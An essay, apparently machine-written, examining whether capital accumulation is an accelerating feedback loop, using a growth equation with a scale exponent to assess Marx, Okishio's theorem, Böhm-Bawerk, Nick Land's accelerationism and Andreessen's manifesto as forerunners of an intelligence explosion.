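# Capital accumulation as a runaway feedback and a forerunner of the intelligence explosion

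## What is a runaway feedback in economic growth?

Capital accumulation is the reinvestment of part of what an economy produces so that it can produce more later. A mill owner sells cloth, spends some of the income on new looms, and has more cloth to sell the next year. Accelerationist writers claim that this cycle already makes industrial capitalism a self-improving loop, and that machine intelligence will complete it. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Land (2014) said that twenty years of his work had been about one question, the shared end towards which the two tend. Some such loop almost certainly exists, but self-feeding loops differ in how their growth rates change. Many slow down as they grow, a savings account grows at a a constant rate as long as the bank pays the same interest, and a few speed up until something breaks.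 The accelerationist claim has its full force only if capitalism is one of the loops that speed up, or will become one once machines do the thinking.

### Feedback, negative and positive

A thermostat is the standard example of negative feedback. It turns the heating on when the room cools below the setting and off when the room warms past it, so it counteracts any departure from the setting. A savings account is an example of positive feedback because the interest it earns increases the balance, which then earns more interest.

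Penn State's course page *Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects* classifies a feedback loop as positive or negative by multiplying the signs of its links. A link is positive if the two quantities move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. More deer cause more road collisions (plus), and more collisions leave fewer deer (minus), so that loop is negative and limits the size of the herd. A positive loop can also amplify a decline. For example, falling profits can cut investment, which can cut profits further.

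The rule does not determine the pace of growth, and a loop can feed itself forever without accelerating in the economist's sense. Economists measure growth in percentages, so growth accelerates only when the percentage rises. At 6% interest, a balance of $100 earns $6 in a year and a balance of $200 earns $12. The dollars come in faster, but the rate stays at 6%, and the balance takes about twelve years to double whatever its size. The same course page makes a common mistake when it concludes that any change accelerates under positive feedback. Land's essay on accelerationism, which the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted, describes commerce and industry as exciting each other in "a runaway process", but that phrase does not distinguish the steady percentage growth of a savings account from explosive growth.

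### Capital, output and productivity

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Capital is the stock of produced things that help to produce other things. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), capital includes machines, buildings, and intellectual property products such as software and research. Intellectual property products supplied 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in business capital in 2024. Capital wears out, so it accumulates only when new investment exceeds the wear.

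More capital and more labour do not account for all growth. In 2025 the output of American private business outside farming rose 2.6%. Capital rose 2.7%, labour 1.1%, and the two combined, weighted by their importance, 1.7%. Output per unit of combined input rose 0.8%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls growth in total factor productivity. Economists usually attribute this remainder to technology, meaning better methods for getting output from the same people and machines, but it also includes any errors in measuring the inputs. The remainder matters a good deal for the accelerationist claim, because reinvestment plainly adds to capital, but it is much harder to establish whether it also improves technology, and by how much.

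Returns to scale describe how much output rises when all inputs rise in the same proportion. Adding a second factory with the same equipment and staff as the first should double output, which economists call constant returns. In a post for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the researcher David Roodman applies this reasoning to the whole world. Doubling the world's workers, machines and skills is like duplicating the world economy, so output doubles. If technology also doubles, each bundle of inputs yields twice as much, and output quadruples. Returns to scale are therefore increasing when technology is counted as an input.

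Capital has diminishing returns when adding more of it, while other inputs stay fixed, raises output by less and less. A weaver with a second loom makes more cloth, but a tenth loom adds almost nothing. Returns to capital can diminish even in an economy with constant or increasing returns to scale.

### One equation, three cases

A single equation covers all the loops described so far:

growth rate = s · y^B

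y is the size of the thing that grows, as a multiple of its starting size, and s is the growth rate at the start. The exponent B is the scale elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in size changes the growth rate by about B percent. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. He uses a form of equation that the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 to world population.

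If B is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as the system gets bigger. If B is zero, the rate is the same at any size, so growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If B is positive, the rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic.

B moves away from zero when the parts of an economy affect each other's growth. Two islands that have no contact and each grow at 2% a year also grow at 2% taken together, so exponential growth requires no interaction between the parts of a system, a point Roodman takes from von Foerster's group. If the islanders meet and compete for the same fishing ground, each island's growth suffers from the other's size, and B turns negative. B can turn positive if they copy each other's inventions, because each island then gains from the other's size. To claim that an economy's growth rate is rising is therefore to claim that the gains from copying outweigh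 the losses from competition.

The table starts all three cases from the same growth rate, 2% a year, compounded continuously.

| | B = −0.5 | B = 0 | B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after one doubling | 1.4% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Growth rate after three doublings | 0.7% | 2% | 6.3% |
| Length of the first doubling | 41 years | 35 years | 29 years |
| Length of the fourth doubling | 117 years | 35 years | 9 years |
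| Size after 20 years (start = 1) | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| Size after 50 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Size after 90 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | about 4,300 |

With B at −0.5, each doubling of size cuts the growth rate by about 29%, because 2 to the power −0.5 is 0.71. The economy never stops growing, and the formula puts no ceiling on its size; only the pace fades. With B at 0.55, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. Twenty-nine years, then twenty, then thirteen, then nine: infinitely many such terms add up to a finite total, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one. The exact solution gives the total. For any B other than zero,

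y = (1 − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where t is the number of years elapsed. When B is positive the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(s·B), and at that moment y is infinite. Here that comes to 1/(0.55 × 0.02), or about 91 years.

A short run of growth figures is poor evidence about B. In the 20-year row, the slowing economy and the accelerating one differ in size by less than a tenth, and a war or a recession could easily hide a gap that small in real data.

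A large s can make growth fast even when B is zero, so fast growth is not evidence of a positive B. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Nearly all neutrons are prompt, meaning they are released as soon as an atom splits, but a small share are delayed, and the pile needed these to reach 1.0006. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both processes are exponential, with B at zero, and differ only in s, so a constant growth rate can produce an explosion in the everyday sense if it is high enough.

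In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that exponential growth is common in nature and society, so finding it somewhere is unremarkable, and that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over long periods. He gave the example of population, which once grew at 0.001% a year and much later at 1%. They disagreed about B, though both could accept that growth feeds on itself.

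### What it means for a formula to reach infinity

Mathematicians call the 91-year mark a finite-time singularity, a date by which the formula exceeds every finite value. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone who works with such models expects output to become infinite. He treats the date as a limit before which something outside the model must change the course of growth.

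*Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a water drop. As the drop forms, the neck that holds it gets thinner, and the thinner it gets, the faster it thins. The equation for this thinning ends in a singularity, but in reality the neck breaks and the drop falls, and the equation no longer applies.

In the worked example, growth becomes implausibly fast well before year 91. By the twentieth doubling, the whole economy, including its power stations, would have to double in about a week. People take longer than that to adopt an invention, and Roodman's post for Open Philanthropy notes that such lags rule out infinity but not very large numbers. Growth might instead level off in the S-shaped curve that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as typical, or it might turn into collapse, and the formula doesn't predict which.

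The date is also sensitive to the inputs. If growth starts at 1% instead of 2%, the singularity is 182 years away instead of 91. If growth starts at 2% but B varies from 0.45 to 0.65, two standard errors either side of Roodman's estimate, the singularity is between 77 and 111 years away. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette call a singularity "movable" if its date depends on the starting value. Von Foerster's group predicted that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, which did not happen.

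Hyperbolic growth can still be a useful model even though it cannot continue forever in a finite world. Exponential growth can't either, and economists use exponentials every day. The difference is that hyperbolic growth would pass every bound by a fixed date. The economist Robert Solow joked about a quantity that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Ord points out that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still fit over an enormous range of sizes. In the example, the economy grows a thousandfold before year 89, so a model that held until then would have been right about nearly everything people cared about, even if it failed afterwards.

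Growth can also outpace every exponential without reaching a singularity, as Ord shows. Suppose the growth rate rises by one percentage point with each doubling, from 2% to 3% to 4% and so on. Doublings then take roughly 35 years, 23 years, 17 years and 14 years. These times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the formula never reaches infinity. No constant B describes such a path. The three cases cover only growth laws of one convenient mathematical form, and a real economy may not follow that form or keep the same B from one century to the next.

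### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is an accelerating improvement in machine intelligence in which machines improve machines. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it "could design even better machines". An explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he wrote, and people would never need to invent anything again.

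Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow overlooks the exponent B. Machines that design better machines form a positive feedback loop, but such a loop can have any value of B. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the work has to wait for something that cleverer machines cannot supply. Like Ord and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they divide self-improving systems into the same three cases, but all three sources set the dividing line at one. Cunningham and Ord do so because they track the absolute amount of progress, whose exponent is 1 + B.

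An intelligence explosion also differs from very fast economic growth. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers running copies of human minds take over skilled work. World output then doubles within months, but no mind in the model is more intelligent than a person.

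## How did Marx describe capital that expands itself?

Almost a century before Good wrote about machines that design machines, Karl Marx described capital as a sum of money that keeps coming back larger. Land's picture of self-propelling capitalism borrows from that description. Marx also thought this process would create its own problems, and that full automation would destroy it.

### The circuit of money

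In *Capital Volume One*, Marx distinguishes two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with it. Marx writes this as C–M–C, commodity to money to commodity, and it ends when the peasant has the clothes. A merchant instead buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. He calls the increment surplus-value, and he calls money that moves in this way capital.

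The merchant never reaches a natural stopping point, because he wants more money and £110 is a limited sum just as £100 was. The money stops being capital if he spends it on himself, and Marx remarks that it won't earn a farthing before doomsday if he locks it in a chest. The end of one circuit is so the start of the next, and Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits". This describes the merchant's motive, and the rate at which his money grows may still fall.

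Trade cannot explain the increment for society as a whole, because whatever a seller gains by overcharging, the buyer loses. Marx answers that the capitalist buys a special commodity called labour-power, a worker's capacity to work for a set time. *Capital Volume II* therefore puts production (P) in the middle of the circuit M–C…P…C′–M′. The mill owner buys cotton, machines and labour-power, the workers make yarn, and the yarn sells for more than the cost of everything that went into it.

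Marx gives the example of a twelve-hour working day. Each hour of labour adds sixpence of value, so the day adds six shillings, but the worker is paid only five, the cost of his daily necessities. He replaces his wage in ten hours, and the other two are surplus labour, worth a shilling to the employer. By the rules of the market, the employer has cheated nobody, because he paid the full price of a day's labour-power and owns what the worker produced that day. The argument depends on the labour theory of value, which holds that a good is worth the labour time society normally needs to make it. Most economists have rejected that theory since the late nineteenth century.

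### Value as an "automatic subject"

Marx describes value as changing from money into goods and back again without being lost, and growing each time. In the older English translation, value takes on "an automatically active character", where the Penguin translation has "automatic subject". Marx took this sense of "subject" from Hegel. It means something that moves itself and stays the same thing while its forms change. The term "self-valorizing value" expresses the same idea, that value increases itself by passing through money and goods.

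People still do all the buying and selling. Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified", someone who counts as a capitalist only so far as he acts to expand his capital. Greed encourages this expansion, but the system doesn't depend on it. An owner who spends his profits and keeps his old machines soon faces rivals with lower costs, so he has to enlarge his capital merely to preserve it. Later in *Capital Volume One*, Marx says competition imposes these requirements on each owner as "external coercive laws". He allows for some personal spending, because successful capitalists acquire expensive tastes, and some display of wealth even becomes a business necessity as evidence of creditworthiness.

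Marx illustrates reinvestment with a master spinner who lays out £10,000, four-fifths on cotton and machinery and one-fifth on wages, and makes a surplus of £2,000. He invests the surplus in the same proportions and it yields £400, which in turn yields £80. The original £10,000 also goes on yielding £2,000 every year, so if he reinvests everything, his total capital grows from £10,000 to £12,000, £14,400 and £17,280. That is 20% a year, with a doubling time of just under four years. Marx writes that "the more the capitalist has accumulated, the more is he able to accumulate." The amount he adds each year does rise, but the growth rate stays at 20%, so B is zero in the growth equation.

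The example also requires extra cotton, machines and workers, all at the old prices. Marx stresses that more capital requires more workers, unless the existing ones work longer or harder.

### Machines and the innovator's profit

An employer can lengthen the working day only so far, but can also gain surplus labour by shortening the part of the day that replaces the wage. If better methods let nine hours of labour produce a worker's daily necessities instead of ten, surplus labour rises from two hours to three while the day stays the same length. Marx calls this gain relative surplus-value.

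Suppose a worker earns five shillings a day and makes twelve articles, each selling for a shilling, half of which pays for materials. The employer is left with a surplus of one shilling. One employer then finds a way to double the output to 24. To sell them all, he cuts the price to tenpence and takes in 20 shillings. Materials now cost him twelve shillings, so after paying the wage he has a surplus of three. His rivals have to copy him. Once they have, the price drops to ninepence, the day's takings fall to 18 shillings, and the surplus returns to one shilling. The extra profit lasts only if workers buy the article or something made with it, because then the cost of labour-power falls for every employer, though no single employer needs to aim at that.

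Accumulation changes technique as well as scale. In *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels edited from drafts after Marx's death, Marx adds that accumulation is a means of raising productivity. Bigger capitals bring better methods, which make further accumulation easier. This seems to imply a positive B, yet Marx concluded that profit would be squeezed.

### Why the loop tends to slow

Marx splits capital in two. Constant capital, c, pays for machines, buildings and materials, which pass on to the product only the value they already have. Variable capital, v, pays wages, and it grows because workers add more value than they cost. With surplus-value as s (a different s from the starting growth rate in the growth equation), the rate of profit is

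s / (c + v)

With c = 50, v = 50 and s = 50, the rate of profit is 50%. The firm then mechanises, and c rises to 150 as the same workers tend more machinery for the same wages. Surplus-value is still 50, but the capital is now 200, so the rate of profit falls to 25% even though the workers hand over the same share of their day. Marx believed that competition pushes c up faster than v across the whole economy, and he inferred that the general rate of profit tends to fall.

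This rate also caps growth financed from profit. Capitalists who reinvest all their profits enlarge their capital by 50% a year in the first case, doubling it in 1.7 years, and by 25% a year in the second, doubling it in 3.1 years. If they consume half their profits, their capital grows half as fast. A single firm can borrow to grow faster than its own profits allow, but capitalists as a class cannot invest more than their total profits unless other people save.

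Marx's examples imply values for B, if the reinvested share of profit stays the same. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, a capital of 1,000 earns 50% and later a capital of 4,000 earns 25%. Capital quadruples while the growth rate halves, so B is −0.5. In another example, capital triples from 6 million to 18 million while the rate of profit halves, so B is about −0.63. Marx invented these figures, so they aren't evidence of how fast real economies grow, but they make precise his claim that total profit keeps rising (from 500 to 1,000 in the first example) while percentage growth falls.

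But Marx is measuring labour time, whereas y in the growth equation usually stands for real output. He thought a falling rate of profit slows the accumulation of value but speeds up the accumulation of useful things. B can therefore be negative for value while it is zero or positive for physical goods such as cloth and steel.

Marx also thought the real puzzle was why profit had fallen so little, and *Capital Vol. III Part III* lists six offsetting forces. Employers can work people longer or harder, and they can push wages below the cost of maintaining a worker. Unemployment supplies cheap labour to new industries that use few machines. Foreign trade brings cheaper food and raw materials. Shareholders in railways and similar ventures settle for modest dividends, which keeps these machine-heavy firms from lowering the general rate of profit. The remaining force, which weakens his case most,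 is that rising productivity makes the machines themselves cheaper. If the firm in the example triples its machinery and each machine costs a third as much, c stays at 50 and the rate of profit stays at 50%. Economic crises also raise the rate of profit, because bankruptcies write down the value of existing capital and the surviving firms earn a better return on what is left.

Marx called his law only a tendency because so many factors offset it, and he thought it showed clearly only in certain circumstances and over long periods. That makes it very hard to test. He did argue that harder work could not hold up the rate of profit for ever. Two workers, even if they lived on air and gave all twelve hours of their day to the employer, would supply 24 hours of surplus labour, half of what 24 workers supply at two hours each.

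### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio found a gap in the argument, which ignored the fact that capitalists don't choose machines that raise their costs. *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit* (Nakatani and Hagiwara, 1997) states his theorem that, if real wages stay constant, a new method that cuts costs at current prices raises the economy's equilibrium rate of profit, provided the method is introduced in a "basic" industry, roughly one whose product goes directly or indirectly into making everything else. A better way of making luxuries does not change that rate.

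A farm economy in which seed is the only capital good shows the mechanism. The figures are tonnes of grain.

| | Old method | New method, same hourly wage | New method, same ratio of profit to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seed | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Profit | 20 | 30 | 12.5 |
| Rate of profit | 25% | 43% | 14% |

The new method uses more seed but only a third of the labour. This is the shift towards constant capital that Marx feared, yet at an unchanged hourly wage the rate of profit rises from 25% to 43%. Farmers adopt the method because it costs 70 tonnes instead of 80, and with a fixed harvest a lower cost means a higher return. Marx derived a falling rate of profit by holding the ratio of profit to wages constant. On this farm that ratio rises from 33% to 150%, because workers produce far more per hour for the same pay.

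Marx's point about workers who live on air is still correct, but it doesn't support his argument. If wages were zero, the old method would return a profit of 80 tonnes on 20 tonnes of seed, or 400%, and the new one 50 on 50, or 100%. This maximum rate of profit can never fall below the rate farmers actually earned with the old method, because they switch only when seed and wages together cost less than before, and seed alone costs even less.

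The theorem is close to arithmetic when the economy has only one crop. Okishio proved that it also holds with many industries, which is less obvious because an innovation changes every price, and a method that is profitable at the old prices could lower the general rate of profit at the new ones. Nakatani and Hagiwara extended the result to new products, provided workers end up no worse off.

The last column of the table shows one reply. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) drops the constant wage and assumes that class struggle keeps the rate of exploitation (the ratio of surplus-value to wages) constant. It derives conditions under which cost-cutting innovation then lowers the rate of profit. On the farm, if workers win back their old share, their hourly wage rises by nearly 90% and the rate of profit falls to 14%. A farmer who went back to the old method would lose money at the new wage.

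*The Okishio Theorem: An Obituary* accepts the theorem's mathematics but disputes its economics. Okishio showed that the rate of profit cannot fall when it is calculated for an economy whose prices have settled. The paper argues that firms may not earn that rate. They buy machines at today's prices and sell the output later, when innovation has made it cheaper, so their actual return can be lower. Nakatani and Hagiwara had already found a weakness in earlier objections of this kind, which require the gap between expectation and outcome to persist in the long run.

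The reply about wages is more convincing, since real wages in industrial countries rose enormously after Marx's time. It also changes his law, because machinery then lowers the rate of profit only if workers capture enough of the gain. The sign of B in Marx's loop therefore depends partly on bargaining over pay. In Solow's growth model, growth slows for a different reason, diminishing returns to capital.

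### Is capital really a subject?

Marxists disagree about how literally to take the "automatic subject". Moishe Postone, in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), took it very seriously. Hegel had described history as the work of a self-moving Spirit, and Postone argued that Marx had found that capital really moves in this way, though it has no mind or self. Postone stressed what he called a treadmill. When productivity doubles everywhere, an hour of work yields twice the goods but the same value, so every producer must keep up with the new pace just to stay in place, even though nobody orders it. Christopher Arthur, in *The New Dialectic and Marx's Capital* (2002), also compared capital's movement to Hegel's logic, but he thought its autonomy was incomplete because it has to draw its surplus from workers who can resist.

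The French communist writer Jacques Camatte went further than either. In *Capital and community* (1976), he rejects every definition of capital as a stock of things or a sum of values. He defines it instead as "value in process", which becomes autonomous once production is only one stage in its circulation. He still holds that value expands only by consuming labour-power. In his essay *The Wandering of Humanity* (1973), he gave up on workers as a force against capital and argued that it had escaped human control and domesticated everyone, including the working class. Of all these readings, this comes closest to describing a runaway, but it concerns who is in control and gives no reason for the growth rate to rise.

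Other Marxists think that such readings mistake how capital appears for what it is. Marx ends his chapter by calling M–C–M′ the formula of capital as it appears "prima facie" in the sphere of circulation, and his remarks that value has an "occult quality" and lays golden eggs sound like mockery. These Marxists see capital as a relation between people who own the means of production and people who must sell their labour to live. Mario Tronti, in *Workers and Capital* (1966), reversed the usual order by arguing that workers' struggles come first and capitalist development responds to them.

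Both camps can cite the same passage of *Capital Volume II*, which Camatte quotes. Marx writes there that self-valorizing value comprises class relations and depends on wage labour, but is also a movement that cannot be grasped as a static thing. The two readings are easier to reconcile than their advocates suggest. Competition among owners can force them to do what none of them chose, while the whole arrangement still stops if nobody comes to work. The disagreement matters most when workers are no longer needed, because machines that replace them would either free capital from its last dependence, which is on labour, or remove the source of its growth.

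### The "Fragment on Machines"

Marx had considered that case in 1857–58, in the notebooks that became the *Grundrisse*. The passage known as the "Fragment on Machines" (reproduced in MR Online, 2019) describes "an automatic system of machinery" driven by a power "that moves itself". The worker steps aside and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Output comes to depend less on hours worked than on the state of science, and invention becomes a business. Marx writes that machines are knowledge in physical form, and that their spread shows how far the "general intellect" has come to govern social life.

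By "general intellect", Marx meant knowledge that a whole society shares, not a forecast of thinking machines. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects the phrase with the March of Intellect, the British enthusiasm for mass education in the 1820s.

Marx argued that capital is a "moving contradiction" because it keeps reducing the labour that production needs while labour time remains its measure of wealth. Unlike accelerationists, he concluded that once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time can't go on measuring it, and production based on exchange value "breaks down". The profit formula gives the same result, because with no workers v and s are both zero, so the rate of profit is zero however large c becomes. Marx's conclusion applies only when the whole economy has automated. A single factory without workers can still sell at the market price and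 earn a normal profit, which in Marx's scheme comes out of the surplus that workers elsewhere produce.

How strongly this counts against runaway growth depends on whether one accepts the labour theory of value. Suppose machines take over all the work on the farm and its 50 tonnes of seed still yield 100. The owner replants everything, and the farm doubles every year for as long as there is land. Measured in labour time, the harvest is worth nothing, so the surplus is zero. Marx would say the owner no longer has capital, since there is nobody to hire, while someone who rejects his theory of value would say the owner's capital is doubling every year.

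Marx expected output to keep growing after the breakdown. He thought workers would have to claim the surplus for themselves, and that production would then grow so fast that everyone's free time would increase too. People would use that time to develop their abilities, which would in turn raise the productive power of labour.

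## Why do accelerationists call capitalism an intelligence explosion?

Nick Land thinks full automation would complete capitalism, whereas Marx thought it would break the system. Land is the best-known of the accelerationists, writers who see modern capitalism as a process that keeps speeding itself up. The critic Benjamin Noys gave them the name, but Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, traces the idea to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In 1972 they asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market, and suggested going further into it instead, to "accelerate the process".

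Land had made his case in two earlier texts. He gave the first, *Meltdown*, as a conference talk in the spring of 1994, according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). It is closer to science fiction than to economics, and describes a "technocapital singularity" that captures the Earth from the Renaissance onwards, as markets "learn to manufacture intelligence". Twenty years later he argued the case in a more orderly way in *Teleoplexy*, an essay published by Urbanomic that starts from an idea in Austrian economics.

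### Roundabout production

The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital*, describes a peasant who lives some way from a spring. The peasant can walk there whenever he is thirsty and drink from his hand. He can spend a day or so hollowing out a pail, then carry home a day's water at a time. Or he can fell several trees, hollow the trunks and lay a channel that brings water to his door. The pail and the channel delay the first drink but then supply more water for less work. Böhm-Bawerk calls such methods roundabout, and he measures roundaboutness by the average time between the work and the finished good. Capital consists of the things people make along the way, like the axe and the pail.

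Land sees this as the "time-structure of capital accumulation". The peasant has to live on what he has saved while he carves his channel, so saving and tool-making are parts of a single act that diverts resources from consumption into better means of production. Land concludes that economics and technology are barely distinct under capitalism, and he calls the combination "techonomic".

Böhm-Bawerk also describes a feedback. If a community's past work covers only a twentieth of this year's needs, it must spend nearly all its labour on the rest. If past work covers half, the community can put half its labour into longer projects, which add to the stock for later years. This feedback has a ceiling, because going from half the labour to all of it only doubles the labour available for longer projects. Böhm-Bawerk thought longer methods always yield more, but "perhaps in decreasing ratio". People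 also want to be paid for waiting, as the economics website Econlib explains, so eventually the extra yield from a longer method isn't worth the delay.

New inventions could move that point, but Böhm-Bawerk took the available techniques as given and left engineers to explain them. Land's argument needs a loop that also produces the inventions. Better technology doesn't always come from longer methods, either. In 1896 Böhm-Bawerk reported an objection from a Mr White, who pointed out that drilling for oil is less roundabout than sending ships to the Arctic to catch whales, and that electric power was more direct than the steam machinery it replaced. Accumulation and invention are therefore more separate than the word "techonomic" suggests.

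### Commerce and industry

In Land's basic circuit, commerce and industry drive each other's growth. He hardly explains how, but an example can show it. A cloth merchant who reaches more customers can sell enough to pay for a power loom. The loom makes cloth cheaper, so more people buy it, and the profit pays for another loom. *Meltdown* adds that wages put a price on each task, which employers can compare with the price of a machine that does the same job. A labour market therefore gives inventors a constant reason to replace workers. Land's circuit is close to Marx's circuit of money, but Land puts machines at the centre, where Marx put workers.

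Land thinks of governments and central banks as governors in the engineer's sense, devices that hold a machine to a steady speed. He expects them to fall behind, because deliberation takes time and faster change leaves less of it. If he is right, acceleration also makes these institutions less able to slow it.

His argument for calling all this an intelligence explosion can be set out in six steps:

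1. Commerce and industry form a positive feedback circuit, because each enlarges the other.
2. A circuit that feeds on its own output normally accelerates.
3. As the circuit closes, it depends less on anything outside it, including human workers and human purposes.
4. Its products include means of calculation and design, such as computers and software, which improve the circuit.
5. Self-reinforcing improvement of this kind is intelligence.
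6. Machine intelligence that improves itself would therefore complete a process that began centuries ago.

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins when a machine becomes a better designer than people. In Land's version, the designer is the whole system of firms, engineers, prices and machines, which has been redesigning itself since the Renaissance, so there is no such starting point. In the 2014 essay he imagines prices steering investment into automation and self-improvement until the price system becomes a thinking machine. *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Linartas Tuomas, 2022), a Lithuanian article on Land's philosophy, reports that Land went further in a 2017 interview and called capitalism and artificial intelligence the same process.

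Some of these steps are factual claims. Commerce and industry do enlarge each other, and this loop produces design tools. Chip designers, for example, use software that runs on earlier chips. Price changes also work as a kind of calculation. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, so people drink less and growers elsewhere plant more, though few of them have heard about the frost.

The claim that feedback produces acceleration is mathematical, and it is false as a general rule. Land equates self-reinforcing improvement with intelligence by definition. He uses "teleoplexy" to mean a self-reinforcing process whose means have become its ends, and simply declares it "indistinguishable from intelligence". Someone who rejects that definition can agree that capitalism reinforces itself without agreeing that it is intelligent.

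The step about autonomy mixes fact and definition. A closed circuit needs nothing from outside, so a circuit that is closing becomes more autonomous by definition. But only evidence can establish whether the actual economy is closing. Land also treats autonomy and automation as the same thing, but a fully automated car plant isn't autonomous, because its owners can still shut it down.

### Andreessen's "techno-capital machine"

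The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and promises that the machine will bring abundance. He explains the mechanism more clearly than Land does. Specialisation and trade lower prices, which leaves people with money to spend, and the extra demand attracts entrepreneurs with new products. He also wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He measures abundance by falling prices and wants as many prices as possible to fall almost to zero.

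Land and Andreessen disagree about who benefits. Land's *Meltdown* calls man "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome. Andreessen writes that the machine "serves us", and he hopes for a population of 50 billion or more. His evidence is the rise in living standards over the past few centuries, but production needed workers throughout that time, so it is weak evidence about a loop that could run without them. Andreessen would answer that human wants are endless and that comparative advantage guarantees work for people at any level of technology. Comparative advantage means that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, but it sets no lower limit on wages.

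Each successive halving of a price also saves buyers less. Suppose a household spends $5,000 a year on energy and keeps using the same amount. When the price halves, it has $2,500 more to spend on other things. The next halving frees only $1,250, and even free energy would save no more than the original $5,000. Andreessen expects cheap energy and intelligence to make all physical goods cheap, which would raise that limit a great deal but not remove it.

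Andreessen does make one claim that amounts to a positive B. He cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which technological advances increase the rate of further advance. He gives no data for it, and he calls for a deliberate effort to make it come true, which a law should not need. Fortune (2023) pointed out that his endless upward spiral leaves out centuries of market crashes. He could reply that growth resumed after each crash, but that would support continued growth, not a rising growth rate.

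### Does mutual excitement accelerate growth?

Land wrote in 2014 that "acceleration is normal behavior" in any circuit stimulated by its own output. A savings account is such a circuit, and it grows at a constant percentage rate.

Having two parts that stimulate each other makes no difference on its own. Suppose that each year commerce gains an amount equal to 4% of industry's size, and industry gains an amount equal to 1% of commerce's size. Commerce settles at twice the size of industry, and both then grow at 2% a year forever, so B is zero. If instead the growth *rate* of each is proportional to the other's size, so that doubling industry doubles commerce's growth rate, then B is 1 and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Land's description of commerce and industry exciting each other fits both cases equally well.

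Land could reply that he means acceleration in the everyday sense, in which the amount added each year rises. That would make the step valid, but any savings account earning compound interest would then count as an explosion too. A more ambitious reply is that his circuit produces inventions as well as looms, and one invention can raise the productivity of every loom at once. That could push B above zero. In economists' long-run growth models, whether it does depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which Land doesn't discuss.

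### Is the thesis true by definition?

In 2017 Land wrote that anything able to feed acceleration consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". It's hard to think of any growth record that would count against this claim. Suppose a state laboratory with no interest in profit discovered a very cheap source of energy, and growth accelerated. By Land's definition the laboratory would be capital, so its discovery wouldn't show that something other than capital can drive acceleration. Or suppose growth slowed for fifty years in countries with free markets. Land describes whatever in capitalism is not creative destruction as "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", so he could attribute the slowdown to those.

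The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes a broader complaint in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a talk he introduces as deliberately impolite. He argues that Land treats objections as symptoms of human panic, and so never has to answer them on their merits. The 2017 essay partly supports this. Land lists among accelerationism's predictions that the reader will be too slow to deal with it coherently, so he can count a critic's confusion as a successful prediction. Land's thesis could still be right even if he argues for it badly.

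The best defence of Land comes from his own 2014 essay. He can define capital however he likes, as long as he leaves open whether anything fits the definition. He did so in that essay, writing that accelerationism has a real object only insofar as a self-intensifying process actually exists, and that research might "confirm or disconfirm" the singularity he expected. This is a much better position than the one he took in 2017, but it requires more evidence. If "capital" means whatever accelerates, the growth of banks, factories and stock markets supports the thesis only once someone has shown that they cause the acceleration. The argument seems stronger than it is because "capital" can mean ordinary business assets in one sentence and the cause of acceleration in the next.

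### Dates without quantities

In *Meltdown*, Land lists these "compression thresholds": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The gaps between them halve each time, from 256 years down to one, so the dates converge on 2012. Urbanomic's *Editors' Introduction* (2012) to Land's collected writings dates the circuit's arrival at infinite density to that year. The exact powers of two suggest that Land chose the arithmetic before the history. He also says the dates follow a "logistic curve", which is odd because the usual logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off.

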